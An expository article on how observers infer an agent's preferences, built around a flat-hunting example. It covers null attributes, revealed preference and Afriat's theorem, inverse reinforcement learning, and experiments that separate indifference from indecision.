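# Inferring an agent's preferences when it says it cares about only a few things

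## What it means to care about only a few things

Preference inference is the attempt to work out how an agent ranks its options from what it does, what it says and how it makes decisions. The agent may be a person, a firm or a machine. One version of the problem arises when the agent names a few things it cares about and adds that nothing else matters to it. That last statement is a claim about its preferences, and it can be false even if no one is lying, because people speak loosely about what they want and often haven't examined it.

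Mara, for instance, is looking for a flat and tells a friend who is helping her that only rent and commuting time matter to her. The flats also differ in noise, light, floor, the age of the kitchen and much else. One cheap flat is above a bar and likely to be noisy, so her friend wants to know how literally to take her.

Decision theorists describe each option in a choice like this as a list of levels, one for each attribute. An attribute is any feature on which options can differ. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making) gives the example of a consultant comparing five offices, each described in a table by its commute, share of clients nearby, services, size and monthly cost.

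A preference is an agent's comparative evaluation of such options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines strict preference, indifference and indecision using a single relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. If A ≽ B and not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B. If neither holds, the agent is undecided. An indifferent agent therefore judges the two options exactly equally good, while an undecided agent has no ranking of them. Much of economics rules out indecision by assuming that preferences are complete.

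### The null attribute

Attribute i is null for an agent if, for any two levels x and y of that attribute and any levels z of all the others, (x, z) ∼ (y, z). For street noise to be null for Mara, she must consider a flat on a quiet street and a flat on a noisy street equally good whenever the two are otherwise identical.

The word "null" comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty. In *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, a formal treatment of that theory, a state of the world is null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts whose results differ only in that state. Bouyssou and Pirlot, like Wakker (1984), define the opposite notion, calling an attribute essential if (x, z) ≻ (y, z) for at least some levels. Every attribute is sure to be either null or essential only if the agent can rank everything, since an attribute on which the agent is undecided may be neither.

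Because of the clause about holding the other attributes fixed, an attribute can be null even when it predicts what an agent chooses. Mara may take flats near a station every time, but distance to the station may still be null because it matters to her only through her commute time, which is already on the list.

If her preferences are also transitive (A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C), her friend can drop a null attribute from the table. Suppose noise is null and she prefers a quiet flat A to some flat B. If A′ is the noisy version of A, then A′ ∼ A and A ≻ B, so A′ ≻ B. Noise never changes how one flat ranks against another. An agent has narrow preferences if all but a few attributes are null, and broad preferences if its ranking depends on many attributes, even if only slightly on most of them.

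Two versions of Mara will serve as a running example. Measure rent in euros a month, and let quiet be 1 for a flat on a quiet street and 0 otherwise. The value of a flat to her is

u = −rent/100 − 0.1 × minutes + w × quiet

Her preferences are narrow, as she claims, if w = 0, while w = 0.4 represents the broad case. A fuller version would have several similar small terms for light, floor and so on, but one is enough for the argument. A minute of commuting is worth 10 euros of rent, and at w = 0.4 quiet is worth 40 euros, or four minutes of commuting.

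A noisy flat with a rent of 900 euros and a 30-minute commute has a value of −12 for both the narrow Mara and the broad one. A quiet flat with the same commute at 930 euros has a value of −12.3 for the narrow Mara, who chooses the noisy flat, and −11.9 for the broad Mara, who chooses the quiet one. If the quiet flat's rent rises to 950 euros, both choose the noisy flat. The two Maras rank a noisy and a quiet flat differently only when the noisy flat's rent and commute, taken together, are as good as the quiet flat's or better by at most the equivalent of 40 euros in rent.

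The weight of an attribute is how much a change in that attribute raises or lowers an option's value. The weights are partly arbitrary, because doubling every coefficient in the formula doesn't change Mara's ranking. The doubling turns 0.4 into 0.8 but leaves the figure of 40 euros the same. A weight of zero also stays zero, so whether w is zero depends on her ranking and not on the analyst's choice of units.

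This is also why asking "what matters to you?" is a poor way to find weights. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common and critical mistake to try to find them by asking whether one attribute is more important than another. In the formula, the coefficient on quiet is four times the coefficient on minutes, yet quiet changes a flat's value by at most 0.4, while a commute of 50 minutes instead of 10 changes it by 4. In their example, a consultant answers questions about trade-offs instead. To the consultant, a gain of 8 percentage points in clients nearby would make up for five more minutes of commuting, and an office with telephone and fax would be worth about 250 dollars a month more than one with no facilities. Mara could likewise be asked how much more rent she would pay for the same flat on a quiet street. If noise is null, the answer is exactly zero.

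### Six things that look like a null attribute

The obvious case is a small weight, as when Mara would pay 40 euros for quiet but thinks that too little to mention. Her statement is then a fair summary, though literally false. Very small weights raise a further difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but a person may clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. One way to model this is with a just noticeable difference, in which the agent prefers A to B only if the gap in value exceeds some threshold. If the broad Mara has a threshold of 0.5, she judges any two flats that differ only in noise to be equal, since the gap is 0.4. She would also overlook a saving of 20 euros, a gap of 0.2. But she prefers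 a flat that is both quiet and 20 euros cheaper, because the gap is 0.6. So noise passes the test of pairwise indifference but still changes her ranking. The argument for striking out the column fails here because her indifference is no longer transitive.

An attribute can also matter only as a tie-breaker. When two flats cost the same and are equally far from work, Mara takes the quiet one, but she would not pay a cent for quiet. Such preferences, in which a later attribute counts only when the earlier ones tie, are called lexicographic. Noise is not null for her, but trade-off questions cannot reveal this because she has no rate of exchange for it. If rents could vary continuously, no positive w would be small enough to represent her preferences. With rents in whole euros and commutes in whole minutes, a w of 0.005 yields the same ranking, so on an ordinary market a tie-breaker and a very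 small weight are equivalent. Some evidence suggests that people break ties in a regular way. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes experiments from 1975 in which people first adjusted pairs of options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until the two seemed equal. When they chose between the same pairs in a later session, they tended to take the option that was better on the more important attribute.

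Some needs go unmentioned because they are already met. Mara needs heating, but every flat she looks at has it. Bouyssou and Pirlot's consultant had likewise ruled out offices that failed certain requirements before drawing up the table of five. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes a person who wants a tasteful flat but draws no distinctions among tasteful ones. Taste makes no difference to this person's choice among the flats that pass, though it makes a large difference across the whole market. Whether an attribute is null therefore depends on the range of levels considered, and an observer who has seen Mara choose only among heated flats has seen only part of that range.

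Other attributes matter only in combination. Mara, for example, cares about the floor only if the building has no lift. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a dinner, where most gourmets want red wine with beef and white with fish, so which wine is better depends on the main course. Someone who checked Mara's attitude to floors only in buildings with lifts would find her indifferent. The formula above cannot represent this, because it adds a separate term for each attribute, so a given change in one attribute always changes the total by the same amount, whatever the others are. Sometimes a better choice of attributes removes the problem. Here, replacing floor and lift with "flights of stairs to climb" lets a sum represent Mara's preferences.

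Indecision can also look like not caring. Suppose one flat is on the ground floor with a garden, another is on the top floor with a view, and Mara can neither rank them nor call them equal. She might naturally say "I don't mind", just as she might if she were indifferent. Making her pick wouldn't show which state she is in. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that an undecided person who has to choose will take something, and a person with complete preferences could have taken the same thing. A small improvement can help distinguish the two states, since a slightly lower rent on one flat should make Mara prefer it if she is indifferent but may leave her still undecided if she is not. There are also several kinds of indecision. A little reflection might lead Mara to one definite ranking, or it might lead her to any of several, or she might remain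 unable to compare the garden with the view however long she thought.

Mara has also never thought to ask whether the bedroom shares a wall with the lift shaft. She has made no judgement about this attribute, which is different from judging it unimportant. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) give an idea of how common this is in *Beyond expert users*. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater, then asked them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material, one at a time. Participants could state a preference straight away or first ask for examples or a technical explanation. None of them stated a preference on every feature without help. They went on to state one in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after an explanation. The study was small and the shopping was imaginary. It also counted any written preference as a success, so it cannot distinguish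 people who discovered a preference from people who wrote one only because they were asked. Still, the results make it hard to treat silence about an attribute as indifference to it.

### Saying and choosing

Mara's statement to her friend and her answer to a question about hypothetical flats are both stated preferences. An observer infers a revealed preference from choices whose consequences Mara bears, such as the lease she signs. Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. On that approach, w is shorthand for a pattern in what Mara picks. Those who regard preferences as mental states treat both her choices and her reports as evidence about w.

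Stated preferences have one large practical advantage. The researcher is not limited to the choice settings that "nature offers", as *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) puts it. Mara may never find two flats on the market that are identical except for noise, but her friend can describe such a pair in a sentence. But descriptions are usually incomplete, and if the friend doesn't say which floor the flats are on, Mara may make her own assumption.

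### Preferences that form when someone asks

So far w has been a fixed number that Mara may or may not know. Many psychologists doubt that such a number exists. They think people often construct a preference when they need one to answer a question, and that different questions lead them to construct different preferences. Slovic applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and his examples include homes.

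The main evidence is preference reversal. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers two bets. The first gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The second gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. Yet 87 percent of those who chose the first bet then set a higher selling price on the second.

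Weights shift in the same way when no gambling is involved. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, and 67 percent of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4 percent of their answers implied the same choice. People give the more important attribute more weight when they choose than when they fill in a figure. Mara might likewise ignore noise when she picks between two flats but give it some weight when her friend asks what rent would make them equally attractive.

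It is now less clear how much of this is real instability. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) observe that stable preferences can produce such gaps if people make errors. Suppose everyone mildly prefers the safer bet, but picks it 80 times in 100 and prices it higher only 55 times in 100 because pricing is harder. The two rates then differ by 25 points although nobody's preference has changed. Across 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones, 80 to 90 percent of the results were compatible with stable preferences. But the newer experiments recorded choices and valuations from the same people, and when O'Donoghue and colleagues used that link, they rejected stability in about 80 percent of 84 groupings. This second test assumes tastes and errors follow a normal distribution, so a rejection could mean only that this assumption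 is wrong. Still, it is much more sensitive than the first test, and it suggests that the method of asking does make a difference, though in no consistent direction.

*The Synthesis of Preference*, a reply from marketing research, treats inherent preferences, or dispositions, as ubiquitous and objects that the constructive view has gone too far. The two positions are easier to combine than they sound, since Mara may have a settled dislike of long commutes but no settled preference about lift shafts.

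Where a person's preferences are unsettled, there may be no fact about what she prefers until she settles them. Thoma argues that a person with vague attitudes may be under some rational pressure to make them precise, but that those attitudes and the theory of rational choice may not determine which precise version to adopt. In Mara's case, w might be zero or 0.4, or it might not have a value yet. If it has no value, "noise makes no difference to me" is neither true nor false. Her friend can still find out whether noise starts to affect her ranking once the question comes up, and whether it does so however the friend words it.

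## What a record of choices can and cannot show

Mara's friend might set aside what Mara says and look at which flats she has rented and which she turned down. Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics that studies such records. In 1938 Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, which raised the question of which sets of choices fit any preference at all. The answer economists now use most often comes from a theorem Afriat published in 1967.

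### Consistency and Afriat's theorem

The theory began with shopping. If a person buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, the purchase reveals that the first is at least as good for that person as the second. If the second would have cost less, the purchase reveals a strict preference, because the person could have bought the second basket and a little extra for the same money. This assumes that the person always has some use for a little extra.

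A shopper's purchases can contradict each other. Suppose coffee costs 1 euro a packet and tea 2 euros, and a shopper buys one coffee and two teas for 5 euros, although two coffees and one tea would have cost 4. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two coffees and one tea, again for 5 euros, although last week's basket would have cost 4. Each purchase reveals a strict preference for the basket bought over the other one, and these preferences cannot both hold if the shopper's preferences have stayed the same.

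Longer cycles count too. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives the general condition, called the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). GARP rules out any chain of baskets in which each purchase reveals its basket to be at least as good as the next, and the last purchase reveals a strict preference for its basket over the first.

Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with every good will satisfy GARP. Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious: if a finite record satisfies GARP, some continuous, strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase in it. To find one, the observer looks for a number u for the utility of each purchased basket, and a positive number λ for what an extra euro was worth at the time, such that for every two purchases s and t

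u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at time t − cost of basket t at time t)

Linear programming can find such numbers or show that none exist. For the shopper above, the difference in cost is −1 both times, so each basket would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits any consistent record of choices. Usually many do, and at least one of them gives every good a positive value. Suppose someone says that only coffee matters to them and has never bought tea. The formula "packets of coffee + 0.01 × packets of tea" predicts the same purchases, as long as a packet of tea has never cost less than a hundredth of the price of a packet of coffee. If tea has been cheaper than that, a smaller number than 0.01 will work. The record would refute the person's claim if it showed them buying tea with money they could have spent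 on coffee, but no finite record can prove the claim.

### Why indifference fits everything

Afriat's theorem assumes that close to every basket there is another that the person strictly prefers. Without some such restriction, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, every possible record fits a person who is indifferent between all baskets. Even the contradictory coffee and tea purchases fit, since someone who doesn't care what is in the basket may buy anything.

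When Mara takes flat A over flat B, she shows at most that A is at least as good for her as B. She may have been just as happy with B and taken A because she had to choose. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, treat this as a general feature of choice data, which they call partial observability. An observer could avoid it by assuming that every choice shows a strict preference, a convention that an earlier version of their paper, *Preference Identification* (2018), calls strong rationalisation. But this would rule out in advance the possibility that Mara is indifferent. If two flats differ only in noise and she takes the quiet one because its listing came first, an observer using the convention would conclude that she prefers quiet. It would be better to let her name every flat she would accept, or put off choosing, and experimenters have tried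 both.

Chambers and colleagues work out what an observer must assume to recover a preference from single picks between pairs of options. Their main condition, local strictness, requires that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y, respectively, such that the first is strictly better than the second. This rules out whole regions of ties. The experiment must also be exhaustive, meaning that the options it uses come arbitrarily close to every possible option and that the agent eventually chooses between every two options used. Finally, the set of preferences the observer considers possible must be closed, meaning that no sequence of preferences in the set converges to one outside it. Under these assumptions, and a technical one about the space of options, all the candidate preferences that fit the choices converge on a single preference as the choices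 accumulate.

The result fails without the last condition. Suppose Bob is choosing among numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger one. Under a rival theory, 0 has the highest value, and the value falls steeply just above 0 and then rises all the way up to 1. If the experiment has used only numbers above 0, an observer can always place the dip so close to 0 that the rival theory fits every choice so far. More generally, whatever the agent's true preference, there are locally strict preferences that fit all the choices made up to any point yet approach total indifference as the experiment grows.

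None of this rules out Mara's claim in advance. Her preferences are locally strict even if noise is null, since a one-cent cut in rent breaks any tie. The set of formulas that fix the weights for rent and commuting and let w take any value from 0 to 1 is also closed. But if the observer assumes that more of any good attribute always makes an option strictly better, no good attribute can be null. To test for narrow preferences, the observer can assume only that an improvement never makes an option worse.

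### When the two Maras choose differently

Suppose Mara chooses between a quiet flat and a noisy one with the same commute. The broad Mara (w = 0.4) will pay up to 40 euros a month for quiet, and the narrow Mara (w = 0) will pay nothing. If Mara makes no errors, each such choice puts a limit on w.

| Extra rent for the quiet flat | Narrow Mara takes | Broad Mara takes | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
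| −20 euros | quiet | quiet | w is at least −0.2 |
| 20 euros | noisy | quiet | noisy: w is at most 0.2; quiet: w is at least 0.2 |
| 60 euros | noisy | noisy | w is at most 0.6 |
| 100 euros | noisy | noisy | w is at most 1 |

To detect whether an attribute matters to an agent, an observer needs choices that the attribute would decide if it mattered. If its weight is small, those are choices in which the attributes the agent named are nearly balanced. If every quiet flat on the market costs at least 60 euros more, Mara can turn down a hundred of them and her friend will know no more than after the first. A single choice with a gap of 20 euros would show whether she gives quiet a small weight or none.

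Smaller price gaps give tighter limits. If Mara turns down quiet at one euro extra but accepts it at one euro less, quiet is worth at most a euro a month to her in either direction. That is close enough to zero for most purposes, although the test would not detect a liking for quiet that only breaks ties.

The attribute also has to vary, unlike the heating in Mara's flats, and it has to vary separately from the attributes she named. Suppose every noisy flat is 20 minutes from her work and every quiet one is 40 minutes away. For the broad Mara, a quiet flat scores 2 points lower for the longer commute and 0.4 higher for quiet, a net loss of 1.6. For a narrow Mara who minds commuting a little less, at 0.08 a minute instead of 0.1, the loss is also 1.6. The two would make the same choices at every rent. Only a quiet flat near work, or a noisy one far away, could separate them. Real markets may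 not include such a flat, which is a reason to construct the options deliberately.

*Revealing Features from Optimal Choice* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem with far weaker assumptions. The observer doesn't know how the agent combines attributes, or even whether the agent likes or dislikes each one. The observer assumes only that each relevant attribute either always counts for an option or always counts against it, and that the agent never chooses an option if another is at least as good on every relevant attribute and better on at least one.

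In their example, party A promises to raise defence spending by 5 and foreign aid by 0, party B raises both by 4, and party C raises defence by 0 and aid by 5. Someone who cares only about defence votes for A if they want more of it and for C if they want less. Someone who cares only about aid also votes for A or C. A vote for B therefore shows that both issues matter to the voter. But a vote for A or C doesn't show which issues matter, and neither does a vote for B if C isn't standing. The vote for B is informative because the voter had two opposite alternatives, one with more defence and less aid and the other with more aid and less defence. Mara's friend needs only choices between pairs because he already knows that she prefers lower rents.

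In their framework, a choice can also show that an attribute does not matter. Suppose Mara can have the same flat at the same rent on a silent, moderately noisy or loud street, and she takes the moderately noisy one. If she disliked noise she would have taken the silent one, and if she liked it she would have taken the loud one. The assumptions rule out a preference for moderate noise, so noise is irrelevant to her. Afriat's shopper could never provide this evidence because every good had a price. A free attribute is a better test of indifference than one that costs money, though a careless pick could produce the same result.

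Often the observer sees only totals, such as how many people rented each flat. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) ask when such totals reveal how many people of each type there are, where a type may consist of everyone who cares about the same attributes. Apart from a few exceptional cases, the shares of the types can be recovered if and only if each type can be paired with a different option that people of that type might choose. Suppose 1,000 people make Mara's claim, and each is either narrow or broad in the way she might be. If quiet flats cost 60 euros extra, everyone takes a noisy one, so the number of broad people could be anything from 0 to 1,000, and observing more people at that price difference would not help. If quiet flats cost 20 euros extra and 300 people take them, then 300 are broad.

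Errors make small weights harder to find. Chambers and colleagues also prove a version of their result for an agent who makes mistakes but picks the preferred option more often than not. The observer chooses the preference that the fewest choices contradict, and the estimate converges on the truth provided exact ties almost never come up, but it can do so slowly. In a common model of error, the odds of picking one option over another are the exponential of the difference in their values. If Mara's formula gives those values, then with a gap of 20 euros the narrow Mara takes the quiet flat about 45 times in 100 and the broad Mara about 55 times. An observer who goes by the majority needs about 270 such choices, more than most people make in a lifetime, to keep the chance of being wrong below one in twenty.

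### Goals and planning errors

Inverse reinforcement learning is a closely related problem in machine learning. The observer knows an agent's policy, a rule for what it does in each situation, and tries to recover its reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the first methods and characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include one useless solution, a reward of zero everywhere, which again represents complete indifference. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal under that reward.

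Ng and Russell got around this problem by adding a criterion. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes their method as choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the most. That reward may not suit a test of narrow preferences. If Mara takes a flat that is both quiet and 20 euros cheaper, it beats the other by 0.2 + w, so a larger w increases the margin. Unless something else limits w, the method will infer that she likes quiet, even though rent alone explains her choice.

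Armstrong and Mindermann identify a deeper ambiguity. People don't always act in their own interest, so the observer has to infer both the agent's reward function and how the agent turns that reward into behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour regardless. When Mara takes a noisy flat that is 20 euros cheaper, she may be indifferent to noise, or she may like quiet and have failed to notice which street the flat was on.

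Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a reward and planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every correct pair reproduces the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Several absurd pairs are barely more complex than that. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward. Another rewards exactly what the agent does and nothing else. A reversed version of the true explanation, in which the agent wants the opposite of everything it seems to want and plans against its own wants, is about as simple as the true one.

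They argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They do prove that absurd explanations are among the simplest, assuming a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

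Seeing an agent in more varied situations removes some of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that an observer can overcome it by watching an agent with the same reward act in sufficiently different environments, or when it discounts the future at two different rates. Their result applies to agents that choose randomly but take better actions more often. This randomness helps an observer rule out complete indifference. An agent with zero reward would take each of two flats half the time, so if Mara takes the cheaper one nine times in ten, rent evidently matters to her.

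But variety alone can't separate an agent's goals from its planning errors. Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer perfect knowledge of the agent's policy, so that further watching adds nothing, and the observer still can't determine the reward function without an assumption about how the agent plans. They call such assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as approximately rational behaviour. People evidently make them all the time, since they judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree. Mara's friend, for example, assumes that she can read a rent and doesn't regularly pick the flat she likes less. If he is wrong about how she plans, he may become confident of a false value for w. Stating the assumption at least lets him see what else to check, such as whether she knew which street was noisy.

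### Should an observer presume narrow preferences?

Suppose all of Mara's recorded choices are between flats whose rents differ by more than 40 euros, so w = 0 and w = 0.4 fit them equally well. The friend might choose w = 0 because it is simpler, which is sensible for some purposes. A formula with fewer terms is easier to estimate from a few choices, and if the rents of the next flats also differ by more than 40 euros, it will predict Mara's choice just as well.

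There is also a psychological reason to expect narrow preferences. Kops and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that people consider every conceivable feature of an option, and they cite the economist Xavier Gabaix's "sparsity" approach, in which the relevant features may be a very small share of the total. Because this is a claim about how people think, it would count in favour of w = 0 even if narrow preferences took longer to describe.

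Simplicity alone can't show what Mara really values. A formula without noise is simpler than one with it, but a formula that also leaves out rent and commuting is simpler still, and complete indifference fits the record too. The friend keeps rent and commuting because he knows from other people that they matter, and he presumably knows something about how people feel about noise as well. Once he uses that knowledge, it isn't clear which theory is simpler, since "Mara is like most tenants" may be a shorter description than "Mara is like most tenants, except that noise makes no difference to her".

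Knowledge of similar people is a better starting point, and the friend can express it as a probability. Suppose 70 in 100 people who make Mara's claim are like the broad Mara and the rest are like the narrow one. Seeing her turn down quiet at 60 euros extra leaves the probability that she is broad at about 70 percent, if errors are rare at that gap. Then she turns it down at 20 euros extra. If she picks the flat she prefers nine times in ten, the probability falls to 21 percent. If she does so only 55 times in 100, as in the earlier model of error, it falls only to 66 percent. The friend's initial belief soon matters little if Mara chooses reliably among flats that test her claim, but it matters a great deal if she chooses erratically or has never faced such a choice.

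The weakness of this approach is the choice of comparison group. Tenants in general may mind noise more than people who say they don't mind it, and Mara may differ from both groups. Judgements about other people also vary with who is judging. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. For an unfamiliar kind of agent, the observer may have no comparison group, and a guess based on human tenants could be worse than admitting that w is unknown.

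## Experiments that separate indifference from indecision

When Mara says she has no preference between two flats, she may mean that they are exactly as good as each other or that she can't rank them. Only the first would support her claim to care only about rent and commuting. If she can't rank a flat with a garden against one with a view, the garden and the view probably both matter to her, and she hasn't worked out how to weigh them.

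### The small-improvement test

Suppose the garden flat and the view flat both cost 900 euros a month and have the same commute. Mara's friend asks which is better, and she says neither. He checks that she prefers the garden flat at 899 euros to the same flat at 900, then offers it to her at 899. If the original flats were equally good, she should now prefer the garden flat to the view flat, because it is better than something exactly as good as the view flat. If she still has no preference, the original flats were not equally good.

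Mara's friend should then repeat the question with the euro off the view flat instead. Mara may secretly like the view flat 5 euros better, in which case a euro off the garden flat won't make her choose it, and he could mistake a small preference for indecision. A euro off the view flat would give her more reason to choose it. If neither discount makes her choose the cheaper flat, she is probably undecided.

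If Mara picks the cheaper flat both times, she valued the two flats equally or within a euro of each other. A large enough improvement can also end indecision. With 300 euros off, Mara might well take the garden flat, so her friend could vary the rent to find the whole range over which she has no preference. If the flats are tied, that range is a single rent.

Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer (2015) looked for ranges of uncertainty in choices between a lottery and a list of rising sums of money. For each sum, subjects marked whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or unsure. They also gave a best estimate of where they would switch. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, point out that only the switching point affected what subjects received, so subjects had no financial reason to report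 their range of uncertainty truthfully.

The test comes from philosophy. Ronald de Sousa used an argument of this kind in 1974, and Joseph Raz made it the mark of incommensurable options in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On Raz's account, two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and some third option is, or could be, better than one of them without being better than the other. Ruth Chang later argued that such options may still be comparable because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For Mara's friend, the difference between parity and incomparability matters little, since neither is a tie.

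A common objection is that uncertainty produces the same pattern. Mara may have a ranking without knowing what it is. Suppose she thinks the garden is worth between 50 euros less and 50 euros more than the view. Cutting the garden flat's rent by a euro shifts that range to between 49 euros less and 51 euros more, so she still can't tell which flat is better. The philosopher John Broome raised a related objection based on vagueness. There may be no exact rent at which "the garden flat is better" becomes true, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

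These objections make it hard to prove that Mara has no ranking, but they do less to weaken the more modest conclusion that she isn't simply indifferent. If gardens and views made no difference to her, she would have nothing to be uncertain or vague about, and a one-euro difference would be enough to settle her choice.

Just noticeable differences are more troublesome, because the test relies on indifference being transitive. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, distinguish thin indifference, which an arbitrarily small change breaks, from thick indifference, which survives small changes. Mara notices a euro when she compares the garden flat with itself, but she may not notice it when she weighs a garden against a view. Adding the euro would then leave her without a preference even if the two flats seemed equally good to her. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens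 (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which arguments of this kind reveal incomplete preferences, and conclude that such arguments need not pose a problem for the possibility of rational choice.

### Third options and chains of trades

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that an observer may be able to tell the two states apart without asking about them. They start from the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of consistency. Suppose Mara lists every flat she would accept from those on offer. If she has ever accepted flat x when flat y was available, the axiom requires her to accept x whenever she accepts y and x is also on offer. This makes sense if accepting x when y is available shows that x is at least as good as y. But an undecided person may accept x only because nothing on offer is better.

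Eliaz and Ok therefore weaken the axiom. Mara must now accept x only if, for every flat she accepts from the list and not just one of them, she has at some time accepted x when that flat was available.

Adding a third flat shows the difference. There are now two identical flats with a view, one at 900 euros and one at 920, and the garden flat still costs 900. The table compares a Mara who finds the garden flat exactly as good as the 920-euro view flat with a Mara who can't rank the garden flat against either view flat.

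| Flats on offer | Accepts if garden and view at 920 tie | Accepts if undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Garden, view at 920 | both | both |
| View at 900, view at 920 | view at 900 | view at 900 |
| Garden, view at 900 | view at 900 | both |
| All three | view at 900 | garden, view at 900 |

The third and fourth rows can separate the two Maras, but the first two can't. The undecided Mara breaks the standard axiom. She accepts the more expensive view flat when the only alternative is the garden flat, but when the cheaper view flat is also on offer, she accepts the garden flat and turns down the more expensive view flat. She satisfies the weaker axiom because she never accepts the more expensive view flat when the cheaper one is available.

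The third option works like the euro in the small-improvement test, since the cheaper flat with a view is a slightly better version of the more expensive one. But any other flat could serve as the third option. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) explains the underlying idea. If Mara is indifferent between two flats, any flat she considers better than one must also be better than the other, and the same holds for flats she considers worse. A single exception shows that she is undecided between the two.

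Even if two options compare in the same way with every other option, this does not show that the agent is indifferent between them. Eliaz and Ok assume indifference in such cases, a condition they call regularity. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that this assumption does not further restrict which choices the theory can explain. If the garden flat and a view flat compared in the same way with every other flat, Mara's choices would look the same whether she judged the two equal or could not compare them. Choices of this kind can therefore establish indecision, but they can establish indifference only by convention.

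Michael Mandler proposed another approach in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (2009), which follows an agent through a sequence of swaps. Mara starts with the view flat at 900 euros. She is willing to exchange it for the garden flat, since she doesn't prefer either, and then to exchange the garden flat for the view flat at 920. She ends up in her original flat, paying 20 euros more. If she had been indifferent at both steps, the view flat would be equally good to her at either rent, so she must have been undecided at one step or the other.

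Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, explains that if a sequence never leads to anything better or worse than the starting point, the agent may have been indifferent throughout. A bad outcome also doesn't show which step involved indecision. A threshold can produce the same outcome without any indecision, since someone offered the 1,000 cups of coffee could swap their way from the unsweetened cup to the sweetest.

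### Paying to postpone a choice

A forced choice can hide indecision, so some experiments let people postpone choosing. Gerasimou quotes a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there.

Gerasimou turns this into a model in which people choose an option only if it is at least as good as every other option on offer, and otherwise defer. An indifferent person can always choose, since each of two equally good flats is at least as good as the other. An undecided person doesn't rank either flat as at least as good as the other, so they never take either when both are available. The choices people do make in this model satisfy the standard axiom, unlike those of the undecided Mara in the table, who accepts any flat that nothing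 else on offer beats.

Deferring a choice is more informative if the person must give something up to do it. A person who finds two flats equally good has no reason to give anything up for more time, because either flat will do. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer used this idea in a 2006 experiment, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe. Subjects faced pairs of options, each consisting of a lottery and a guaranteed sum of money. They could wait a week before choosing between the two, or commit to one immediately and receive a slightly improved version of it. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted subjects as undecided if they preferred waiting to committing to either improved option, even though waiting meant giving up the improvement whichever option they later took.

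The experiment thus combines deferral with the small-improvement test. Someone who found the lottery and the money equally good should have committed to either one, since its improved version would be better than both originals. Ok and Tserenjigmid list the experiment among those that document incomplete preferences. But even subjects with a clear ranking on the day might have paid to wait if they expected their tastes to change during the week.

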